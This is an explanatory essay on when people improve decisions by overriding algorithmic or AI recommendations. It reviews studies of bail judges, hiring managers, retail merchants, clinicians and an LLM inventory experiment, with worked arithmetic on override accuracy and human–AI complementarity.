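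Accountability can also push executives towards the AI. Suppose the board knows that the AI advised against the new shops. If the chief executive opens them anyway and they fail, she will find it hard to defend overruling the AI, so she might follow advice that she privately thinks is wrong. In Capgemini's survey, 24% were concerned about pressure to prove that their decisions are better than AI's. That was the least common concern on the list, but it will presumably grow if boards come to expect an AI opinion on every large decision.

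## Do people improve decisions when they override the AI?

Nearly all users in the SAS survey overrode AI recommendations at least sometimes. Overriding helps if the person is right more often than the AI on the cases she overrides. Accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter, because there she does what the AI recommends.

Suppose a company has 1,000 vacancies, and software recommends one applicant for each. Managers accept the recommendation 900 times and hire someone else 100 times. Of the 100 recommended applicants they rejected, 60 would have done well in the job. If 50 of the 100 people they hired instead do well, the company has 10 fewer good hires than if the managers had always followed the software. If 70 do well, it has 10 more.

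$$\text{change in right decisions} = \text{overrides} \times (\text{person's accuracy on them} - \text{AI's accuracy on them})$$

A manager who makes much worse choices than the software overall can still improve decisions by overriding it. She might choose well only 65% of the time, against the software's 85%, but if she overrides it only for applicants she has worked with before, she may choose better than it does for them. A manager who is better than the software on average will still make decisions worse if she overrides it in cases where it would have chosen better.

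In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right only when the AI is wrong, unlike in hiring, where the manager's applicant and the software's can both be good. So overrides improve decisions only if they are right more than half the time, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the AI would have been right on 60 of 100 overridden cases, the person was right on the other 40, and the overrides led to 20 fewer right decisions. Being right more than half the time is hard when the AI is good, because someone who overrode a 90% accurate AI at random would be right only 10% of the time. People have to be able to find the cases where the AI is probably wrong.

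To apply the test, we need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the AI. Usually we don't know this. For example, when a manager passes over the applicant the AI recommended, nobody sees how well that applicant would have done the job.

### Judges and a bail algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there should release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, which means few missed court dates and few arrests for new crimes. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age and past convictions, scores the risk from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention.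 Judges can override it for any reason.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

When a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation, we can check her decision by seeing whether he turns up for his trial. We can't check a decision to detain him this way, because he can't miss a court date while he is in jail. Misconduct is visible only among the people judges release, a problem called selective observation. We can't solve it by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same scores. If judges are any good at spotting risk, the people they detained were more dangerous than their scores suggested, so this assumption would make the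 algorithm look better than it is.

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to detain more people than it recommends, even if she would rank defendants' risk the same way. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

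To estimate how those 80% would have behaved, they used the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so for people arrested at the same time and place, it is more or less chance which judge they get. All the judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off on the risk score and take every defendant at or below it. These are the people the algorithm would release.
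2. For each judge, plot the share of this group that she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
3. Draw the best-fitting line through the 62 points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. If a judge released everyone in the group, nobody's conduct would be hidden, so this value estimates the misconduct rate of the whole group.
4. Repeat for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate from about 70% to 100%.

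The third step is an extrapolation, but usually a short one, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The effect of a judge's discretion is then

$$\Delta = \text{her misconduct rate} - \text{the algorithm's misconduct rate at her release rate}$$

Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, the same share as the algorithm recommends. The estimated misconduct rate among the defendants the algorithm would release is 13.8%. If 16% of the people she releases miss court or are arrested again, her Δ is 2.2 percentage points (16% − 13.8%), and her overrides have made the decisions worse.

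On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. This last estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, but even the low end of its plausible range is about 40%.

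Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the city's misconduct rate from 15.9%, the rate among people judges released, to 14.7%, but the number of incidents would have risen. Judges released 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 132 of them later committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 cases, 15 more, while letting 170 more people await trial at home.

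The judges might also seem to do worse than the algorithm because they have different aims. A judge who cares much more about preventing violence than missed court dates could do badly on the combined measure but well on her own. But the result was similar when the economists counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse in every group of defendants they checked, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A more sophisticated model that used the same facts did better still, outperforming 95% of judges.

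### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a high-skill group and a low-skill group. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the high-skill group includes every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did do worse. As a group, though, their misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The gap doesn't seem to be due to luck, because a judge whose results were one point worse than another's in the first half of her cases tended to be 0.69 points worse in the second half.

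The better judges overrode recommendations no less often than the others. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. The better judges did not differ clearly from the others in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training.

Both groups also treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way. To check this, the economists trained a model on each group's past decisions, using only those facts. Each model weighed age and criminal record as its group did, but consistently. The two models performed almost identically, slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from private information, which the models left out.

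The judges got most of their information from a written report, including private information that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. Low-skill judges were more likely than the others to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with "aggravating factors" that do predict misconduct, such as an official's note that the defendant was a threat to others.

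Low-skill judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the defendant. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a very violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Such crimes are rare, and usually a different judge had released that person, so the case is little help in judging the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them is only borderline significant, but the economists also found that the extra detentions didn't reduce the misconduct rate.

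High-skill judges were less likely to demand money as a condition of release and more likely to require supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight than the low-skill ones on defendants' mental health, addictions and finances, and less on race. The survey was small. All the comparisons between the groups are correlations, so a judge who started ordering addiction treatment might not become better at predicting misconduct.

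### Managers and a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines a real case similar to the company with 1,000 vacancies. It covers 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whoever they wanted.

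Staff turnover was the firms' main problem. Half the workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the economists judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Workers hired after a site introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, but managers often overruled the test. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions possible with their applicants.

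Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, which suggests that they weren't making exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't. Hires stayed about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even after the economists controlled for the site and the mix of applicants. They estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

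The economists could see whom managers hired but not whom they offered jobs to, which weakens this comparison. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. The result held when the economists kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers should rarely have run out of green ones.

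Another comparison tests overrides more directly. Managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired the same person in a later month, so the economists could compare how long that person stayed with how long the person chosen first stayed. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiring a red over better-rated applicants was therefore usually a mistake, but the evidence against hiring a yellow over a green is weak.

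Managers might have accepted workers who would leave sooner in order to get faster ones. The firms also recorded output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

### Merchants and a stocking tool

A retailer can avoid the problem of missing outcomes more easily than a court, because it can follow the tool in some shops and the merchant in others, then compare profits on the same product. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a car parts retailer. The tool flagged products for removal from particular shops. For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of those shops and let the merchants decide in the rest.

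The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool learns from past sales and has little data on a new part, whereas a merchant may know that the cars it fits are getting old enough to need it. For a part that has sold for ten years, the merchant probably knows little that isn't already in the sales figures.

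Five years later, the same two researchers and a third found the opposite overall result at a chain that sells spare parts. In the experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. Profitability was 4.92% higher than when the company left everything to the algorithm.

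The kind of control the merchants had may matter. In the 2020 experiment, they overruled the tool's decision. In the 2025 experiment, they corrected a number that went into the algorithm, which then calculated the stock. A merchant who knows that demand will rise can pass on that knowledge without deciding how many parts each shop should hold. The products in the 2020 experiment were also ones the tool had recommended dropping, and merchants may be slow to give up on products they chose. We can't tell which difference matters without an experiment that changes only one of them.

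The two experiments had similar results for growing products. These products made up about 3% of the range in the 2025 data, and merchants cut the average squared error of the forecasts for them by more than half, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error barely changed (2.26 against 2.25), though merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five of them. The fifth of products that earned the most accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, while the changes reduced profits on some low-earning products.

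A wider review of forecasting also found mixed results. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which people had adjusted a system's predictions. The adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, especially when the cut was large.

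### Recommendations and blame

So far, the override test has treated the recommendation as information that a person can use or reject. But a recommendation may also change the consequences she faces if she is wrong, so a judge, for example, may have a reason to follow advice that she doubts.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two effects. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether an algorithm rated each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The algorithm calculated risk as before, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If they used the algorithm only as a source of information, their decisions should have stayed the same.

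Instead, judges became about 50% more likely to let low-risk and moderate-risk defendants off money bail, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Some of this increase came from the same reform requiring judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they were already doing in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30–40% to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk.

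She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge doesn't really need an algorithm to see that such a person is low-risk, so the prediction can't have made much difference. The use of money bail for this group still fell by about 15 percentage points.

Albright suggests that a recommendation lets judges avoid some of the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases a man on her own initiative and he commits a crime, the mistake is hers. If the state recommended releasing him, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Albright's evidence fits this account, but she didn't measure blame directly, and judges may instead have taken the recommendation as the state's view of how lenient they ought to be. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models joint human–machine decisions by treating the recommendation as a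 default that people are reluctant to depart from, as when a doctor fears the consequences of not following the recommended procedure.

Blame doesn't fully explain how judges respond to recommendations. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes a personal risk, yet the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did this in 54% of the cases where detention was recommended. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that algorithms have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky may therefore be unusual, perhaps because many judges there already wanted to do what was recommended.

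If recommendations do change what people dare to decide, the override test misses part of the harm, because it doesn't count the good overrides that people avoid making for fear of blame. A wrong recommendation can also do harm directly. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a prison term for each type of case. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended term, and the mistakes affected the sentences that judges gave.

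### Overriding a pricing algorithm

The outcome of overriding a pricing algorithm depends on how competitors respond, unlike in bail or hiring. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 300 participants played competing firms. A third of them set prices themselves. Another third could choose, at the start of each of five games, to get an algorithm's price recommendations, which they could override in any round. The rest could choose to hand over pricing to the algorithm for the whole game.

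Each market had two firms and 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm as long as the price was no more than 4. If both firms charged 4, they shared the customers and earned 4 × 30 = 120 each. The algorithm had learned to keep prices at 4. It charged 4 as long as the other firm did, dropped to 1 if the other firm undercut it, and went back to 4 once both had charged 1.

Suppose two firms use the algorithm and one manager overrides it to charge 3. She gets all the customers and earns 3 × 60 = 180, which is 60 more than if she had followed the recommendation. In the next round the other firm charges 1. If she follows her own algorithm's recommendation to do the same, she earns 30. Her total over the two rounds is 210, compared with 240 if she had followed the algorithm throughout, so her override looks like an improvement only if we count the first round alone.

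Depending on the game and the version, between 45% and 86% of participants chose to use the algorithm. More did so when they could override it, which suggests that a veto makes people more willing to accept an algorithm. But use fell over time in both versions. In the first game, prices were highest where participants could hand over pricing completely. By the last game, prices in both versions were below those in markets where nobody had an algorithm. Normann and colleagues attribute this to repeated overrides and to players undercutting the algorithm's prices, which discouraged others from using it.

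Whether the overrides improved decisions depends on whose interests count. The firms would have earned more if everyone had followed the algorithm, but the overrides helped customers, who would otherwise have paid the highest price they could bear.

### When private information justifies an override

The bail and retail studies both suggest that a person can improve on an AI if she knows something that it doesn't. But having real information isn't enough, because people add noise whenever they intervene. The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues gives the exact condition for forecasts. Let ε be the tool's error and η the change that the merchant makes, so that the error after the change is ε + η. If we ignore any constant bias, the spread of the new errors is

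$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

This is smaller than the tool's original spread, Var(ε), only if

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon, \eta) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\eta)$$

The covariance between people's changes and the tool's error has to be negative, because a useful change goes in the opposite direction to the error. It also has to be large enough in magnitude to offset the noise the changes add.

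Suppose a tool's forecast for a brake pad is always 20 units off, and is too high as often as it is too low. Its squared error is 20² = 400. A merchant who changes the forecast by 20 units removes the error if she picks the right direction, but doubles it to 40 if she picks the wrong one, for a squared error of 1,600. She needs to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than the tool. If she changes it by only 4 units, the squared error is 16² = 256 when she is right and 24² = 576 when she is wrong, so she needs to be right more than 55% of the time. A merchant who picks the right direction 60% of the time therefore has useful information, but she will improve the forecast with 4-unit changes and make it worse with 20-unit changes.

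In the 2025 experiment, the merchants passed this test. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance of the errors but offset 4,130 of it, so the variance fell by about 1,770. The low-skill judges may have failed the test because, like the brake-pad merchant when she makes large changes, they reacted too strongly to weak evidence. An out-of-state address might help a little in predicting whether a defendant will come to court, but not enough to justify detaining him.

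A judge also has to choose between release and detention, and so can't act on a weak hint by making a small change, as a merchant can. In decisions like these, a person does better to follow the AI unless their information is strong enough to justify reversing its recommendation.

An override is harder to justify when someone could give the information to the AI instead. Much of what the better judges used was already in the written report, and Angelova and colleagues suggest that algorithms should include it. For example, the score could take addiction treatment into account for every defendant, including those who come before less skilled judges. Discretion is more useful when the information is hard to record or arrives too late. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the managers they studied were filling simple jobs and generally didn't supervise the people they hired. They think managers'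 private impressions may be more useful in skilled and complex jobs, where a questionnaire covers less of what matters.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and others that found no measurable justification for most departures from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors have strong reasons to get these decisions right and nobody to impress. They may depart from the guidelines because they know more than the guidelines cover, but they may also be overconfident about their own families.

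The minister's tip to the chief executive meets these standards. It is strong enough to reverse the recommendation, and she may not be able to share it with the AI because she received it in confidence.

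## When do a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

Suppose a doctor and an AI each check the same 100 scans for fractures. Both are right about 66 scans, only the AI is right about 19, only the doctor is right about 9, and both are wrong about the other 6. Alone, the AI scores 85% (66 + 19) and the doctor scores 75% (66 + 9).

Now the doctor sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. Where the two agree, she keeps the shared answer, so only the 28 disagreements can change her score. Let k be the share of the 19 AI-only scans on which she ends up with the AI's right answer, and c the share of the 9 doctor-only scans on which she sticks to her own right answer. The pair's score, as a percentage, is

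$$66 + 19k + 9c$$

If k is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the pair scores 66 + 17.1 + 4.5 = 87.6%, which is better than either alone. If k falls to 0.7 and c stays the same, the pair scores 83.8%, which is augmentation but not complementarity. The difference between the two scores comes entirely from how she handles about four scans in every 100.

To beat the AI, the pair has to score more than 85%, which means that

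$$9c > 19(1 - k)$$

As with overrides, her corrections (the left side) have to outnumber her new errors (the right side). The more of the AI's right answers she rejects, the more of its errors she has to catch:

| Share of the AI's right answers she accepts (k) | Share of its errors she has to correct (c) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | more than 0 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.21 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.42 |
| 0.7 | more than 0.63 |
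| 0.6 | more than 0.84 |
| 0.5 | impossible |

If she tossed a coin for every disagreement, she would score 80%, halfway between her own score and the AI's. If she knew only that the AI is right more often than she is, she would do best to follow it every time, which would score 85%. To do better, she needs some sign of which of them is right in a particular case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* cites a proof that a rule using only the two overall accuracies usually can't beat both the person and the AI.

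The same paper calls this inequality human correction. Algorithmic correction is the corresponding condition for the AI. It requires the AI to correct more of the person's errors than the number of right answers it leads her to drop, so 19k > 9(1 − c). If she never rejects an answer that she and the AI share, the pair does better than either alone exactly when both conditions hold. When the AI is better than the person, human correction is enough, because it then implies algorithmic correction.

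### Seven groups of clinicians

The paper tests these conditions on data from seven clinical tasks. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis without help, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Its counts also let us work out k and c for each task:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | k | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
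| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone on the first three tasks, where the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. On the other four, the AI alone was 3 to 11 points better than the clinicians alone, and the pair scored between the two.

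On the four tasks where the pair fell short, clinicians seem to have relied on the AI too little. They rarely accepted its right answer when their own was wrong. With the knee scans, they kept their own wrong answer in 238 of 284 such cases. The design may have encouraged this, since people may find it harder to change an answer once they have committed to it. The paper calls the failure a "dominance trap" and suggests that people rely so heavily on a strong AI that they stop correcting it. But on these four tasks, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong stuck to their answer at least 85% of the time.

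The clinicians accepted about a third of the AI's corrections for both ulcerative colitis and small-bowel lesions, but only the colitis clinicians, working with the AI, did better than the AI alone. They were already better than the AI, so they needed to accept only a few of its corrections to outperform both the AI and their own unaided decisions. The small-bowel clinicians were worse than the AI and needed to accept many more.

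### The average over hundreds of results

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same reversal on a much larger scale in their 2024 meta-analysis. MIT Sloan (2024) described it as the first large meta-analysis on when human–AI combinations are useful. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the pair did better.

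| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 |
| Pair against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| – when people alone were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| – when the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 |

The average shortfall of 0.23 is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. It probably makes pairs look slightly worse than they are, because scores are noisy. Whichever of the person or the AI did better alone in an experiment was partly lucky, and the pair was compared with that score.

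Results differed statistically significantly between decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain for creation tasks was not itself statistically significant, since it rests on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide naturally, so that a person may have the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

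They argue that the reversal occurs because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They compare the fake hotel reviews with another task from the same experiments, identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, and the interface and participant pool were the same. But people alone were right about 81% of the birds, compared with 55% of the reviews. With the AI's help, they got 90% of the birds right, well above either people or the AI alone.

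The clinical counts suggest a simpler explanation. People may stay close to their own first answer whatever they are judging, which does little harm when they are better than the AI and a lot when they are worse. The colitis and small-bowel clinicians used the AI's advice in nearly the same way, but only one group did better with the AI than the AI did alone. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, people who are worse than the AI have to learn to recognise its mistakes. If the simpler explanation is right, they could improve a lot just by moving closer to the AI's answers, though that alone would never make them better than the AI.

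*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that pairs were catching up. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues makes that less likely. Its studies, almost none of which were in the first analysis, still showed a shortfall of 0.35, or 0.20 after leaving out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that measured the AI alone. The shortfall therefore isn't just a product of the older, simpler systems in the first analysis. We can't conclude that it is growing, because the tasks and participants changed along with the AI.

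The update also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as tentative, since they tested each feature separately and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

One objection to the whole literature is that participants had little chance to learn to work well with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence that studies with this feedback had better results. Someone who never finds out which of her overrides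 were mistakes is unlikely to learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who uses the same software for a year might learn this if she hears how her patients turned out.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Good advice is not enough if people combine it badly with what they already know. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence.

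Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example how much independence matters. In its example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a second alarm based on separate evidence raises that to 83%.

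Now suppose the AI only re-reads the scan the doctor has read and always reaches the same answer. Its alarm adds no information, so the chance that the patient has the disease is still 6.5%. If she treats the alarm as an independent second opinion, she will think the chance is 83% and may start treating a patient who is very likely healthy.

Amin and colleagues break down the effect of advice into two parts:

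$$\text{gain from advice} = \text{value of its new information} - \text{cost of using it badly}$$

Someone who used the advice perfectly would lose nothing by having it, because she could always ignore it. For anyone else, it can do more harm than good even if it contains real information.

They then work out when this happens. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number, and her loss is the squared error. Each source of evidence has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose that her background knowledge has a precision of 1, her own evidence also has a precision of 1, and the AI's evidence has a precision of a. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. She knows how precise each source is but wrongly assumes that there is no overlap. Her expected loss is

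$$\frac{1}{2+a} + \frac{2\lambda a}{(2+a)^2}$$

The first term is what she would lose if the sources really were independent, and the second is the loss added by their overlap. Alone, she would lose 1/2 and the AI would lose 1/(1 + a).

Comparing these losses gives two thresholds. The AI's advice helps her only if its precision is above the first, and the pair beats the AI only if its precision is below the second:

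$$a_{\text{help}} = 4\lambda - 2 \qquad a_{\text{replace}} = \frac{1 - 2\lambda + \sqrt{(1-2\lambda)^2 + 16\lambda}}{4\lambda}$$

When the overlap is half or less, the first threshold is zero or negative, so even a weak AI helps. The table shows the range of AI precision in which the pair decides better than either the person or the AI alone. The person's own evidence has a precision of 1, so an AI at 2.6 has evidence 2.6 times as precise as hers.

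| Overlap | The pair starts to beat her at | The AI starts to beat the pair at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | any precision | 5.7 |
| 25% | any precision | 2.6 |
| 50% | any precision | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | never beats both | 1 or less |

The more the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, the narrower the range of AI precision in which the two decide better together than either would alone. If they draw on much the same evidence, a weak AI misleads her and a strong one does better without her, with almost nothing in between. If their evidence differs, the pair can do better than the AI alone even when the AI is several times as precise as she is. The chief executive with a minister's tip is in a good position in this respect, because the AI doesn't have access to what the minister told her.

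For a given overlap, an AI that keeps improving eventually passes the second threshold and does better alone. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, provided that the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources. They conclude that, in their model, automation eventually does better than a person working with AI if people don't get better at using it. This result applies to people who neglect correlation. Someone who correctly allowed for the overlap and had any evidence the AI lacked would always add something, however good the AI became.

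The model leaves out the radiologists' other mistake because it assumes the person gives the AI's evidence the right weight relative to her own. Amin and colleagues also don't measure how much the evidence of people and AI overlaps in real jobs. The thresholds therefore explain how advice can do harm, but a hospital can't yet use them to determine whether its own software is in the useful range.

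### Too little reliance and too much

Margondai and colleagues describe another experiment in which good advice made little difference. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. If the physicians had copied its answers, they would have gained about 18 points instead of two. These physicians, like the clinicians with the knee scans, probably had a low k.

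In other experiments, c is low because people follow wrong advice. In a mammography experiment, radiologists were right about 80% of the time, but only 20% to 45% of the time when what they believed was an AI suggested the wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. If we assume the radiologists would have got 80% of cases right alone, c was roughly 0.25 to 0.56. In our example, with k at 0.9, a c of 0.25 would be just enough for the person and AI together to beat the AI alone.

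People may also check less carefully when the AI is better. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The "dominance trap" describes this mechanism, though it doesn't seem to be what went wrong in the clinical data. It also means k and c aren't fixed traits of a person. Better software will be right more often, but the staff using it may catch fewer of the mistakes that remain.

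In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school named the extreme case of over-reliance "cognitive surrender". According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, it happens when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". The person doesn't weigh the advice at all, unlike in ordinary over-reliance, where a doctor, for example, might check an AI's reading and be wrongly persuaded by it.

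A doctor who surrenders has k = 1 and c = 0, so she scores 85%, the same as the AI. That is 10 points better than she would do alone, and slightly better than the 83.8% scored by the doctor who thinks about every case. But she is no longer a safeguard against the AI's errors. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60% because the hospital had bought a different scanner, hers would fall to 60% too, while patients and managers would believe that a doctor was checking.

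The Straits Times also describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. They could presumably see the object, so they didn't lack information. In studies like this, we can't assume that a person will step in just because she is present.

### An experiment in which the pair won

The most detailed recent example of a person and an AI together beating either alone comes from stock control. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a classroom game managing the stock of fashion products. In each period, they decided how many units to order. Ordering too few lost sales, and ordering too many added storage costs. The demand figures came from H&M's real sales.

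Two kinds of software could help. One was a standard algorithm that calculates an order from past demand, assuming that demand will stay much the same and that every order will arrive. The other was a large language model that was given the algorithm's recommendation, the product's description and the date. It could depart from the recommendation, and it wrote out its reasons.

Each participant played three games, each with a different arrangement, in random order, though some didn't finish all three. The researchers scored each game by dividing the profit by what a perfect manager would earn by meeting all the demand with nothing left over.

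| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The language model, using the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

To test for complementarity, Baek and colleagues compared the people who saw both recommendations with whichever did better, the person without the language model or the language model without the person. The pair averaged 0.5338, about 10% better than the 0.4842 averaged by the better alternative. If the pair had no real advantage, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.0001).

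The "person alone" in this comparison still had the algorithm's recommendation. The experiment therefore shows that people and the language model complement each other when both have the algorithm, but it didn't include people with no help. They would probably have done worse, so including them is unlikely to have changed the result.

People improved on the language model by noticing things it missed. They changed its orders most often just after a jump in demand. When ordering blazers, they ordered less than the model recommended during the summer and more as autumn approached. In another game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The language model detected this only sometimes. Participants ordered more than it recommended in the later periods, which made up for the lost deliveries.

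These are the same kinds of reasoning that made the language model better than the algorithm. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the language model were doing similar work but making different mistakes. This fits the arithmetic and the model of overlap, because the pair can gain only from cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

An average gain could also arise without anyone working well with the AI. If weak players copied the language model and strong players ignored it, the group's average score would be higher than both the model's score and the average score of people playing alone. Yet no player would have scored higher than the better of the model's score and their own score without it. To rule this out, we would like to know how each person would have scored on the same game with and without the model, but each person played each game only once.

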